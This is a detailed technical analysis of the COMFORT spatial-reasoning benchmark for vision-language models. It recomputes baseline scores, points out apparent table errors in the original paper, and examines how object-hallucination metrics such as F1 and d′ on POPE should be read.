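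These limits are easier to use than the random row alone. A model with a cosine error of 40 beats random answers by more than five points, but so could a responder that gives meaningless answers near 0.5. A score well below 35.4 is good evidence that the model's probabilities follow the ball in the right direction, and a score well above 61.2 is evidence that they follow it in the wrong direction. The limits apply to averages over many curves, so a single curve can fall outside them by chance.

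### Right answers that lose points

The perfect yes/no responder matches the answer key exactly and still has a cosine error of 24.0. Its curve is the hemisphere curve, so its cosine error is the distance between the two reference curves. They agree at 0 and 180 degrees and are furthest apart near the boundary. At 80 degrees, for example, the responder gives 1 and the cosine curve is only 0.59. The average squared gap simplifies to

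0.375 − (sum of cos θ over the 17 yes positions) / 36 = 0.375 − 11.43/36 = 0.0575

and the square root is 0.240. The perfect graded responder has the same distance to cover in the other direction, so its hemisphere error is also 24.0.

Without normalization, a responder could reduce the penalty by being less confident. If it gave 0.84 for every yes and 0.20 for every no, its cosine error would be 15.5, the lowest possible for a responder with these 17 yes positions and only two levels of confidence. Normalization prevents this by stretching 0.84 to 1 and 0.20 to 0, which returns the error to 24.0. A model that sorts every position correctly into yes and no, with nothing in between, cannot score below 24.0, however cautious its original probabilities were. When two models both have cosine errors in the low twenties, the difference may depend more on how gradually their answers change than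 on how often they are right.

Opposition error gives an even odder result for the perfect yes/no responder, which scores 23.6, while the undecided responder, which ignores the picture, scores 0. The reversed graded responder also scores 0, though it is wrong at 34 of the 36 positions. Only accuracy and the two region-parsing errors reveal the reversed responder's mistakes. Its curve differs from the cosine curve by |cos θ|, so its cosine error is √(1/2), or 70.7 after multiplying by 100, which is worse than that of any responder that ignores the picture.

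Real models can score very close to these reversed responders. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the reference curve by 180 degrees to test for language conventions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's "left" answers had a cosine error of 70.0, almost the same as the reversed graded responder's. XComposer2, which switches more sharply between yes and no, had 80.9, close to the 83.2 a reversed yes/no responder would have. Both models had the direction right by the English convention, so the high errors came entirely from the choice of reference curve. If a model scores above 61.2, a sensible first step is to rotate the curve by 180 degrees and recompute the error.

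### The two positions at 90 degrees

The perfect yes/no responder's opposition error comes entirely from two positions, straight in front and straight behind, where the correct answer to both "left" and "right" is no. The two answers sum to 0 instead of 1 at these positions and to exactly 1 at the other 34, so the error is √(2/36), or 0.236. Answering yes to both would make the sum 2 and leave the error the same. The responder could only get an error of 0 by giving 0.5 for both answers at these positions, or by calling them left but not right.

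At the same two positions, both at 90 degrees, the perfect graded responder's yes probability is exactly 0.5. COMFORT counts this as a no, so both answers are correct. If that probability were only 0.01 higher, both answers would be wrong and the responder's accuracy would fall from 100 to 94.4 per cent.

The published always-yes row gives a hemisphere error of 68.7, but the paper excludes 90 degrees from the region of acceptability, which would make the error 72.6. Counting the two positions at 90 degrees as inside would give √(17/36), or 68.7, but it would also give always-yes an accuracy of 52.8 per cent, and the published accuracy is 47.2. The two published figures can both be right only if accuracy and hemisphere error used different boundaries, or if normalization turned the constant yes into a constant no, as the previous section suggested.

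GPT-4o's scores help to decide between these explanations, though the paper does not make this comparison. On the "in front of" questions, GPT-4o was 80.0 per cent accurate against the English key and 25.6 per cent against the reversed key. At 34 of the positions, the correct answer is yes under exactly one key, so any answer is right under one key and wrong under the other. At the two positions 90 degrees to either side, the correct answer is no under both keys, so only a no counts towards either accuracy, and it counts towards both. The two accuracies add up to 105.6, the highest total possible, so GPT-4o must have answered no every time at those two positions.

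The published hemisphere and cosine errors, also given for both directions, allow a similar calculation of GPT-4o's average normalized probability at 90 degrees. It is about 0.02 if the hemisphere curve is 0 there, and about 0.98 if the curve is 1. Only the first value fits a model that always answered no. For the "behind" questions, the two possible values are 0.06 and 0.94, and the lower one again fits better because the model answered no at nine out of ten of these positions. The calculation is approximate because the published errors may be averages over several curves, but the two values are too far apart for this to matter much. The hemisphere curve used for the models therefore seems to exclude 90 degrees, as the paper states, and the 68.7 most likely comes from normalization.

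A test can avoid the problem by leaving out borderline cases. Jawaid and colleagues' scene generator rejects any scene near a decision boundary and records how far each remaining scene is from the nearest boundary. If COMFORT dropped its two positions at 90 degrees for each relation, 17 yes positions and 17 no positions would remain. Always-yes and always-no would both have an accuracy of 50 per cent and a hemisphere error of 70.7. The perfect yes/no responder's opposition error would fall from 23.6 to 0, and its cosine error from 24.0 to 21.5. The test would lose little, since people disagree about where "left" ends and an answer at exactly 90 degrees is weak evidence of whether a model can find the ball.

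## What nine models scored on controlled scenes

Zhang and colleagues ran COMFORT on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and on eight open models of about the same age or older. The open models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. "7B" in a model's name means 7 billion parameters. The table below gives the COMFORT-BALL results for the English convention, with three calculated responders for comparison.

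| Model or responder | Accuracy (%) | Cosine error | Hemisphere error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XComposer2 | 92.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| MiniCPM-V | 81.0 | 22.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.2 | 25.7 | 37.6 |
| GLaMM | 55.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 47.5 | 52.1 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 | 20.7 | 33.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2 | 43.9 | 57.8 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 47.2 | 43.0 | 55.5 |
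| Perfect yes/no | 100 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 52.8 | 35.4 | 50.0 |
| Always yes | 47.2 | 61.2 | 72.6 |

The accuracies come from the paper's appendix. Its main results table gives three of them to different models, a discrepancy discussed below.

The three BLIP models (the two InstructBLIPs and mBLIP) show no sign of using the ball's position. Their errors all fall within the range for responders that ignore the picture, 35.4 to 61.2 for the cosine curve and 49.9 to 72.6 for the hemisphere curve. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to object hallucination (see the next section).

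### The model that says yes to everything has the second-lowest error

LLaVA-1.5-7B ties for last place in accuracy but has the second-lowest cosine error. Its accuracy is 47.2 per cent on each of the four relations and stays the same when the answer key is reversed. A model that answered yes to all 720 questions would get exactly these accuracy scores, and few other sets of answers would. GPT-4o is nearly twice as accurate, but its cosine error is higher, at 27.4 compared with 20.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

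LLaVA's error is low because its probability of answering yes rises and falls with the ball's position, most clearly for left and right, even though it never falls to 0.5. The cosine error is 11.9 for "left", 13.0 for "right", 24.8 for "in front of" and 32.9 for "behind", which is only slightly better than the 35.4 of an undecided responder. The average of 20.7 therefore combines good information about the left-right axis with much weaker information about the front-back axis.

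Most of GPT-4o's cosine error comes from its sharp switch between yes and no. A perfect yes/no responder scores 24.0, which is already about three quarters of GPT-4o's error once both are squared. The errors that Zhang and colleagues publish for each direction and its opposite show how sharp the switch is. From the formulas,

average of p̂(1 − p̂) = (0.75 − error² − opposite error²) / 2

with errors on the scale from 0 to 1. This average is 0 for a model whose normalized probabilities are all 0 or 1, and 0.125 for the cosine curve. For the "left" questions it comes to about 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for LLaVA-1.5-7B (calculated from the published errors, and approximate because each may average several curves). GPT-4o therefore answers almost entirely in certainties, while LLaVA's curve is about as gradual as the cosine curve itself.

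Error against the hemisphere curve is lower when a model's probabilities switch sharply, and GPT-4o does better on this measure, with 27.5 against LLaVA's 33.7. LLaVA's probabilities would still be useful to someone who could read them, since a threshold near the middle of their range would probably recover most of the correct answers about left and right.

XComposer2 is the best of the nine models on all three measures, but its lead over LLaVA in cosine error is only 0.7 points. That lead means little unless we know how much the scores vary between runs.

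### Which directions do the models assume?

Zhang and colleagues found that six of the nine models have their lowest average cosine error under the reflected convention, the one used in English. For the three BLIP models, no convention gives a clearly lower error than the others.

GPT-4o's average errors are 27.4 for the reflected convention, 49.7 for the translated and 55.5 for the rotated. A model that answered only yes or no and followed the English convention perfectly would score 24.0, 53.6 and 53.6 (calculated from the formulas), so GPT-4o is close to ideal. Each of the two wrong conventions agrees with English on one of the two axes, which keeps their errors from being higher.

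An average can make a preference look more uniform than it is. GLaMM, a model trained to link phrases to regions of the picture, is classed as following the English convention because its average error is 33.0 under that convention and 39.5 under the translated one. On the "in front of" questions, its error is 42.9 for the English direction and 43.9 for the opposite one, so it has almost no preference there. Its overall preference comes mostly from the "behind" and "right" questions.

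GPT-4o's performance drops sharply and varies a great deal when one ball is exactly behind the other, where "behind" should be most certain. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows the same pattern for "right". Zhang and colleagues interpret these dips as sensitivity to other conventions. This is plausible for "behind", which Hausa and English use differently, but the dip could also come from difficulty with two balls lined up in the picture.

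### Whose viewpoint do they use?

For COMFORT-CAR, the error columns in the table below show how well each model's answers fit the viewpoints of the camera, the woman and the relatum when the question doesn't specify a viewpoint. The accuracy columns show how often the model answers correctly when the question specifies each of these viewpoints.

| Model or responder | Error: camera | Error: woman | Error: relatum | Accuracy: camera | Accuracy: woman | Accuracy: relatum |
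|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XComposer2 | 15.8 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 85.6 | 53.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 78.3 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| MiniCPM-V | 26.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4 | 44.4 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.8 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 47.5 | 47.3 |
| GLaMM | 24.0 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 47.7 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
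| InstructBLIP-7B | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 43.5 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Camera only, graded | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Camera only, yes/no | 24.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The last two rows are calculated for hypothetical responders that see the scene perfectly but always answer from the camera's viewpoint, even when the question specifies another.

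When no viewpoint is named, the same six models clearly prefer the camera's. The evidence is the gap between the columns, because a responder that ignores the picture has the same average error in all three. This gap matters more than the camera error alone. For example, GPT-4o's camera error of 35.1 is no better than an undecided responder's, but that responder would also score about 35 for the woman and the relatum, where GPT-4o scores about 51.

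Even GPT-4o's preferred viewpoint depends on the spatial relation. For "right", its error is 24.3 from the camera's viewpoint and 57.3 from the relatum's. For "behind", its error is slightly lower from the relatum's viewpoint (36.7) than from the camera's (38.3). Zhang and colleagues found that models generally did better on left and right than on front and behind.

### Fifty per cent without guessing

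When the question names the woman's or the relatum's viewpoint, no model gets more than 53.4 per cent right. Zhang and colleagues call this close to chance and conclude that the models can't switch flexibly between frames of reference. The conclusion is sound, but a score near 50 per cent here doesn't mean the models were guessing.

The woman always faces right, and every relatum faces left or right, so their axes are at right angles to the camera's. Suppose a model is asked whether the ball is to the left of the car from the woman's viewpoint, but answers from the camera's. The region that counts as left contains 17 of the 36 positions for each viewpoint, and the two regions share 8. The answer is yes from both viewpoints at those 8 positions, and no from both at the 10 positions outside both regions. The model is therefore right at 18 of 36 positions, or 50 per cent, even though it locates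 the ball correctly every time.

XComposer2 fits this explanation well. It scores 85.6 per cent from the camera's viewpoint, 53.2 from the woman's and 51.0 from the relatum's. Its cosine error for the woman's viewpoint falls only from 51.4 to 49.8 when the question specifies that viewpoint. The simplest explanation is that the model ignored the request. The scores of LLaVA-1.5-13B and GLaMM have a different explanation, because a model that answers yes to nearly every question gets 47 per cent.

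GPT-4o is harder to classify. When the question asks for the woman's viewpoint, its error for that viewpoint falls from 51.3 to 44.9, but its accuracy also falls, by 5.7 points. The lower error may reflect a small shift towards her frame, but less confident probabilities would also lower it, even if the model understood her view no better.

Grading the answers to questions about the woman's viewpoint against the answer key for the camera's viewpoint would distinguish these explanations, because a model that ignored the request and answered from the camera's viewpoint would score highly, while one that guessed would not. Zhang and colleagues plot the curves for these questions against all three viewpoints, but in their tables they score each answer only against the requested viewpoint.

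They suggest that the models tend to answer from the camera's viewpoint because of their training data. Captions on the internet usually describe a picture as it looks on the screen, so "left" rarely means the left of someone inside the picture.

### Does naming the camera make models worse?

If a model already assumes the camera's viewpoint, adding "From the camera's viewpoint" should change nothing. The published results suggest otherwise:

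| Model | No viewpoint named (%) | Camera named (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 66.6 | 51.6 | −15.0 |
| GLaMM | 57.8 | 47.2 | −10.6 |
| XComposer2 | 92.6 | 85.6 | −7.0 |
| MiniCPM-V | 77.2 | 72.4 | −4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.8 | 55.2 | −2.6 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 52.8 | 51.9 | −0.9 |
| InstructBLIP (both) | 47.2 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 78.3 | +4.6 |

GLaMM's change seems to reflect a stronger tendency to answer yes. Its accuracy falls to exactly the score that always answering yes would give, while its cosine error falls slightly, from 24.0 to 23.3. Almost all of XComposer2's loss in accuracy comes from "behind", where its score falls from 91.4 to 65.4 per cent. Its scores on the other three relations change by less than two points.

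One problem with these comparisons is that the pictures seem to differ between the two columns. When no viewpoint is named, the woman's and the relatum's frames give identical errors on "in front of" and "behind" for all nine models. This would happen if every relatum faced left, because the two frames would then agree about which side is the front. The accuracies for each relation are also all multiples of 1/360, which matches ten relata at 36 positions. When the camera is named, values such as 65.4 and 49.0 per cent fit multiples of 1/720 but not 1/360, which matches the same ten relata facing both ways.

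If this inference is right, the second column includes scenes that the first does not, and the changes reflect both the wording and the pictures. The direction a car faces shouldn't affect an answer from the camera's viewpoint, but it may affect these models' answers. Running both prompts on the same pictures would show how much the wording matters.

The other problem is that GLaMM and the two LLaVA models change places between the paper's tables:

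| Published result | GLaMM | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALL accuracy, main text | 47.2 | 63.2 | 55.3 |
| BALL accuracy, appendix | 55.3 | 47.2 | 63.2 |
| CAR camera error with no viewpoint named, main text | 21.4 | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| CAR camera error with no viewpoint named, appendix | 24.0 | 21.4 | 20.8 |

In both cases, the main text gives the same three numbers as the appendix, but shifted by one model. Copying a list ordered LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, GLaMM into a table that starts with GLaMM would produce this shift. The appendix is therefore more likely to be right, so this section uses its figures.

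If the main text had the right order instead, LLaVA-1.5-13B would lose about 6 points and LLaVA-1.5-7B about 11. The average loss for the three models is 9.4 points under either order. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy would be 63.2 per cent, still far below GPT-4o's 89.2. However, its low score would need a different explanation, because a model with 63.2 per cent accuracy does not answer yes to every question.

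### Four directions in 109 languages

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4o changes its convention with the language of the question. They started with 132 languages and removed 23 in which GPT-4o failed to answer yes or no as instructed, or in which the machine translation failed a check by translating it back. The remaining 109 may therefore be the languages that GPT-4o handles best. (Yoruba is on the list of removed languages but also has a row of results.)

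To save computation, they used only the four exact directions, which changes what a good cosine error looks like. At the four positions, the reference values for "left" are 1 on the left, 0 on the right, and 0.5 in front and behind. A perfect yes/no responder gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it is off by 0.5 at two positions:

√[ (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 ] = 0.354

It scores 35.4 on the four directions, compared with 24.0 on the full circle. An undecided responder also scores 35.4, because it is off by 0.5 at the other two positions. So does a responder that wrongly says yes to "left" for a ball straight in front, since 1 and 0 are equally far from 0.5. The four-direction score therefore doesn't show whether a responder wrongly says yes for objects at right angles to the direction in the question.

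The table below compares GPT-4o's errors under the three conventions, all from the camera's viewpoint, with those of a perfect yes/no responder that follows the English convention.

| Language or responder | Reflected | Rotated | Translated | Usual convention of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | Reflected |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | Rotated |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | Translated |
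| Perfect yes/no, English convention (calculated) | 35.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 | Reflected |

An error of 35.8 is within half a point of what a perfect yes/no responder would score, so it is better than it looks out of context. The errors differ between the three conventions, which rules out an undecided model, because that would score 35.4 under all of them. Some of the English answers could still be wrong, because hedged probabilities in some pictures can offset mistakes in others.

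GPT-4o's error is only about five points higher in Tamil and Hausa than in English. If all its answers were fully confident, missing the exact direction in roughly a fifth of the question sets would add that much error. In both languages, the English convention fits its answers far better than the one speakers usually prefer. A model that followed Hausa usage would have its lowest error in the translated column, where GPT-4o's error is 53.0.

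GPT-4o has lower error in Swedish (33.5), Turkish (33.6) and Igbo (33.8) than in English, and all three scores are below that of a perfect yes/no responder. GPT-4o can't be more accurate than that responder, so the lower scores must come from less certain answers at some positions. Ranking languages by this error would therefore partly rank them by how uncertain GPT-4o's answers are.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that English conventions may dominate other languages in multilingual models. The results support this for GPT-4o, with two reservations. First, the language test follows the COMFORT-CAR set-up, in which every relatum has a front, but the contrast between English and Hausa concerns objects without fronts, such as trees. Speakers might describe a car or a dog differently. Second, the questions were machine-translated and may not be worded as a Hausa speaker would ask them. A fairer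 test would have native speakers write questions about the two balls, then ask both GPT-4o and those speakers to answer them.

### Four columns under the wrong headings

The main results table also lists variant spread, prediction noise, symmetry error and opposition error, in that order. Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4o's opposition error is not significantly better than the 44.2 of random answers, but the table gives it as 14.2 on BALL and 16.7 on CAR, which is far better. The noise column lists 43.1 and 38.8 for GPT-4o, which match the text's claim.

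Misplaced columns would explain this mismatch. They would also explain mBLIP-BLOOMZ's noise score of 60.7 on CAR, since the score cannot exceed 50 unless the filter delays or distorts the curve.

GPT-4o's answers also show that its opposition error on BALL can't be 14.2. When the ball is straight in front or straight behind, GPT-4o answers no to both "left" and "right", with normalized probabilities close to 0. Those two positions alone produce an opposition error of 23.6, as they do for the perfect yes/no responder. The same calculation for "in front of" and "behind" gives about 22, so the overall error must be at least about 23. If all its answers were fully confident and its mistakes on opposite questions never coincided, the error would be about 51. The 43.1 from the noise column falls between these limits.

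The models' figures make sense if the four columns are really in the order symmetry, opposition, spread, noise. The two baseline rows already fit the printed headings, since an always-yes responder should score 100 for opposition and 0 for the rest. Here are some of the BALL results in the inferred order:

| Model or responder | Symmetry error | Opposition error | Variant spread | Prediction noise |
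|---|---|---|---|---|
| XComposer2 | 19.2 | 13.7 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| MiniCPM-V | 19.2 | 29.8 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.2 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 43.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 43.7 | 54.1 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Random answers (published) | 42.5 | 44.2 | 28.3 | 26.6 |

The mBLIP row supports the new order. mBLIP does no better than random on accuracy and cosine error, so its symmetry error and variant spread should also be roughly random. In the new order, they are within about a point of the random row's values, but under the printed headings they would be 13 and 15 points away.

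This is still an inference from the numbers. According to the instructions for Zhang and colleagues' released code, running "gather_results.py" in its "comprehensive" mode produces this table, so the order of the script's output columns would confirm or refute the inference.

With the columns in this order, the statement about GPT-4o's opposition error matches the data, but it is easy to misread. A responder that gave only 0 or 1 would score 43.1 if it answered yes to both opposite questions, or no to both, in 19 per cent of the pictures. If it tossed a coin for each answer, it would contradict itself in half the pictures and score 70.7. The random baseline scores only 44.2 because it draws probabilities from the whole range, many of them near the middle. GPT-4o contradicts itself much less often than it would by tossing a coin, but it is fully confident when it does.

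In the new order, LLaVA-1.5-7B now looks like the steadiest model, with the lowest variant spread and noise, although it answers yes to every question. XComposer2 combines low scores on these measures with high accuracy, so the paper's favourable view of it still holds. The findings about conventions and viewpoints also hold, because they don't depend on these four columns.

### Later models on COMFORT and similar tests

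Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer or specially trained open models on COMFORT's questions in *Constella*. They were mainly interested in a training method that uses enlarged views of the objects, although the finished model sees only the original picture. Training on 2,500 questions about photographs raised the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from 72.3 to 74.8 per cent on COMFORT, the highest score of the 13. A smaller version rose from 66.4 to 74.5 per cent. GeoAnchor-2B scored lowest, at 46.1 per cent.

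Each of these accuracies combines different questions, so they can't be compared directly with the BALL and CAR scores above. They also don't show whether the models have learned to change viewpoint. Suppose a score weights the four COMFORT-CAR prompts equally, and the answer key for the prompt that specifies no viewpoint uses the camera's. A model with perfect vision that always answered from the camera's viewpoint would get 100 per cent on two prompts and 50 on the other two, for an average of 75. XComposer2's published accuracies would average 70.6. If Fan and colleagues weighted the prompts in a similar way, a model could match their best result by always answering correctly from the camera's viewpoint.

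Other researchers have built image sets with a similar design. *Keep it SymPL* (2026) introduced COMFORT#, which focuses on viewpoints other than the camera's and uses twelve types of object. COMFORT VI uses differences in size to give a misleading impression of where objects are, and COMFORT Multi tests whether a model's answers stay consistent across viewpoints.

The closest evidence on leading commercial models comes from *FrameEvidence* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 on multiple-choice questions in Chinese about scenes shown in up to five pictures. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and one person who answered a sample of the questions scored 98.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 scored 40.6 per cent with no worked examples in the prompt and 50.0 per cent with three. Claude scored 39.2 per cent with none and 41.7 per cent with three.

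Only half of the questions compare viewpoints. The others test whether a model can tell when the pictures don't contain enough information, so the overall scores don't measure viewpoint-taking alone. On the viewpoint questions, no model answered correctly from all three viewpoints in more than 5 of 48 groups. Luo and colleagues set GPT-5.6 to low reasoning effort and limited Claude's answers to 32 tokens, and both models might do better if allowed to reason more. Still, these later models showed the same weakness that COMFORT found in the models of 2024.

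## Questions about whether an object is there

Some models report things that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by asking each model about one object in the scene and one that was missing. They report the resulting score, object F1, beside the spatial scores in COMFORT's main table and use it to explain part of the BLIP models' poor results.

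### How POPE asks about objects

The best-known test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Yifan Li, Yifan Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Models answer questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of which are about objects that are in the photograph. In the most common version, the answer key comes from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects.

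POPE has three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random set uses randomly chosen objects, and the popular set uses objects that are common across the image collection. The adversarial set uses objects that fit the scene, such as a fork for a photograph of a dinner table without one. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together, without checking the picture, should do worst on the adversarial set.

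Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, give LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy as 90.4 per cent on the random set, 88.0 on the popular set and 82.2 on the adversarial set. They also give its yes rate, which is the share of all questions that it answers with yes. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, these two figures are enough to work out both kinds of error:

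hit rate H = accuracy + yes rate − 0.5

false-alarm rate F = yes rate − accuracy + 0.5

The hit rate is the share of present objects that the model confirms, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. LLaVA's hit rate is 0.90 on all three sets, while its false-alarm rate rises from 0.09 to 0.14 to 0.26 (calculated from the published figures).

The hit rates match because the three sets seem to reuse the same questions about objects that are present. The same calculation for the nine models in *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) also gives each model the same hit rate on all three sets. If so, the 600 questions per model include at most 400 different ones, and the overall scores are less precise than they would be with 600 different questions.

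The answer key can also be wrong. If the people who marked a photograph overlooked a chair, POPE can ask about the chair as an absent object and count a model's correct "yes" as a false alarm. This is most likely in the adversarial set, because objects that usually accompany the others in a scene are also the most likely to be present but unmarked. When good models differ by only a few points, a few per cent of wrong labels could change their ranking.

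### What F1 rewards

F1 combines two questions about a model's yes answers. Precision is the share of those answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms, which is the hit rate again. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this simplifies to

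F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If present and absent objects are equally common, dividing by the number of present objects gives

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

A responder that ignores the picture says yes equally often to present and absent objects. Its yes rates for present objects (H) and absent objects (F) therefore both equal its overall yes rate y, and its F1 is 2y / (1 + 2y), which rises with y. Always saying yes scores 66.7%, tossing a coin 50.0% and always saying no 0%, although all three are right half the time.

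Some researchers compute a second F1 that treats "no" as the answer to detect, then average the two. This removes the advantage of answering "yes", since a model that always gives the same answer scores 66.7 on one F1 and 0 on the other, averaging 33.3. A third method pools the counts for both answers before computing F1, which gives the same number as accuracy.

| Responder | H | F | Accuracy (%) | F1 for "yes" | F1 averaged over both answers |
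|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Misses half, invents nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 75 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

The first and last rows have the same F1 for "yes", 66.7. One responder confirms every object it is asked about, while the other never invents an object but misses half of the objects that are present. An F1 score reported as a measure of hallucination may therefore reflect no hallucination at all.

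### Which F1 does COMFORT report?

Zhang and colleagues don't say which version of F1 they used. The table below gives their object F1 next to spatial accuracy for the camera's viewpoint. The BALL accuracies come from the paper's appendix, as in the previous section.

| Model | BALL: object F1 | BALL: spatial accuracy (%) | CAR: object F1 | CAR: spatial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 66.7 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 47.2 |
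| InstructBLIP-13B | 67.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 47.2 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 99.1 | 47.5 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| GLaMM | 100.0 | 55.3 | 99.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 47.2 | 88.6 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.0 | 63.2 | 98.6 | 51.6 |
| XComposer2 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| MiniCPM-V | 66.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 89.2 | 94.5 | 78.3 |

The paper prints an object F1 of 50.0 both for random answers and for always saying yes. No version of F1 explains all of these numbers comfortably:

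- With F1 for "yes", InstructBLIP-7B's 66.7 on both parts is what always saying yes would give. But then the printed always-yes score should also be 66.7.
- With F1 averaged over both answers, mBLIP's 33.3 on CAR is what a constant answer would give. But then the always-yes score should be 33.3, and InstructBLIP-7B would have landed on exactly 66.7 twice by coincidence.
- With pooled counts, both printed baselines are correct. But mBLIP would have got two thirds of the CAR questions wrong, which is worse than not looking at the pictures.

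The scores are most likely F1 for "yes", because four of the 18 model scores are between 66.7 and 67.3, close to what a program that always says yes would get. If so, mBLIP's 33.3 could mean that it said yes to only a fifth of the objects that were there and to none that were absent. The printed always-yes baseline of 50.0 would then be an important mistake, because it makes InstructBLIP-7B seem nearly 17 points better than a program that always says yes, when the two would have the same score.

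MiniCPM-V's score on BALL is puzzling for another reason. Zhang and colleagues write that it had no object hallucinations there, yet its F1 is 66.8. Both can be true if MiniCPM-V answered yes for about half of the objects that were present and never for an absent one, like the last responder in the table above. The same F1 could equally come from answering yes to nearly every question. Publishing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would show which it did.

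### Does hallucination explain the spatial failures?

COMFORT's scores give little support to the idea that object hallucination helps explain the BLIP models' poor spatial results. On BALL, mBLIP has an object F1 of 99.1 but a spatial accuracy of 47.5 per cent, so it could recognise which objects were there but did poorly at judging where they were. GLaMM's object scores are nearly perfect on both parts of COMFORT, yet its spatial accuracy is close to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude from GLaMM's results that recognising individual objects doesn't automatically help with the relations between them.

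MiniCPM-V has one of the lowest object scores on BALL but the third-highest spatial accuracy. Across the nine models, the correlation between object score and spatial accuracy is about 0.2 on BALL and 0.4 on CAR (calculated from the table). With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from 0.

The explanation also has a logical gap, because COMFORT's spatial questions only mention objects that are in the scene. A model that would wrongly confirm an absent umbrella never gets a spatial question about it, so this habit can't directly cause a wrong spatial answer. Failing to see an object that is there could cause one, but that error isn't a hallucination.

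InstructBLIP-7B's object and spatial scores on both parts of COMFORT are exactly what a model would get by always answering yes. A bias towards yes would therefore explain both results. If so, its object score is weak evidence of whether it can tell that an object is present.

### Telling objects apart and leaning towards yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two things that F1 mixes, which are how well the responder can tell present objects from absent ones and how readily it says yes. The theory assumes that each question gives the responder some evidence that the object is there. The amount varies between questions but is higher on average when the object is present. The responder says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

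Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative criterion means a lean towards yes, and a positive one means a lean towards no. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the value with a share p of the standard normal distribution below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A responder that ignores the picture has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0 however often it answers yes. Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, analysts adjust those rates slightly before using the formula.

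Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) publish the counts needed for this calculation in *CAST*. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends more to the image when asked for a description than when asked another kind of question. Their method measures the difference between the two cases in the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input, and averages it over 1,000 examples. Whenever the model answers a question, the method adds 1.5 times that average difference to the outputs of 100 heads. Each row below covers 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects, and the columns after false alarms are calculated from the counts.

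| POPE set and model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy (%) | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, unchanged | 1,360 | 274 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular, with CAST | 1,277 | 120 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random, unchanged | 1,340 | 197 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random, with CAST | 1,290 | 83 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 2.68 | +0.26 |

For the first row, H is 0.907 and F is 0.183. The corresponding z values are 1.32 and −0.91, which give a d′ of 2.23 and a c of −0.21.

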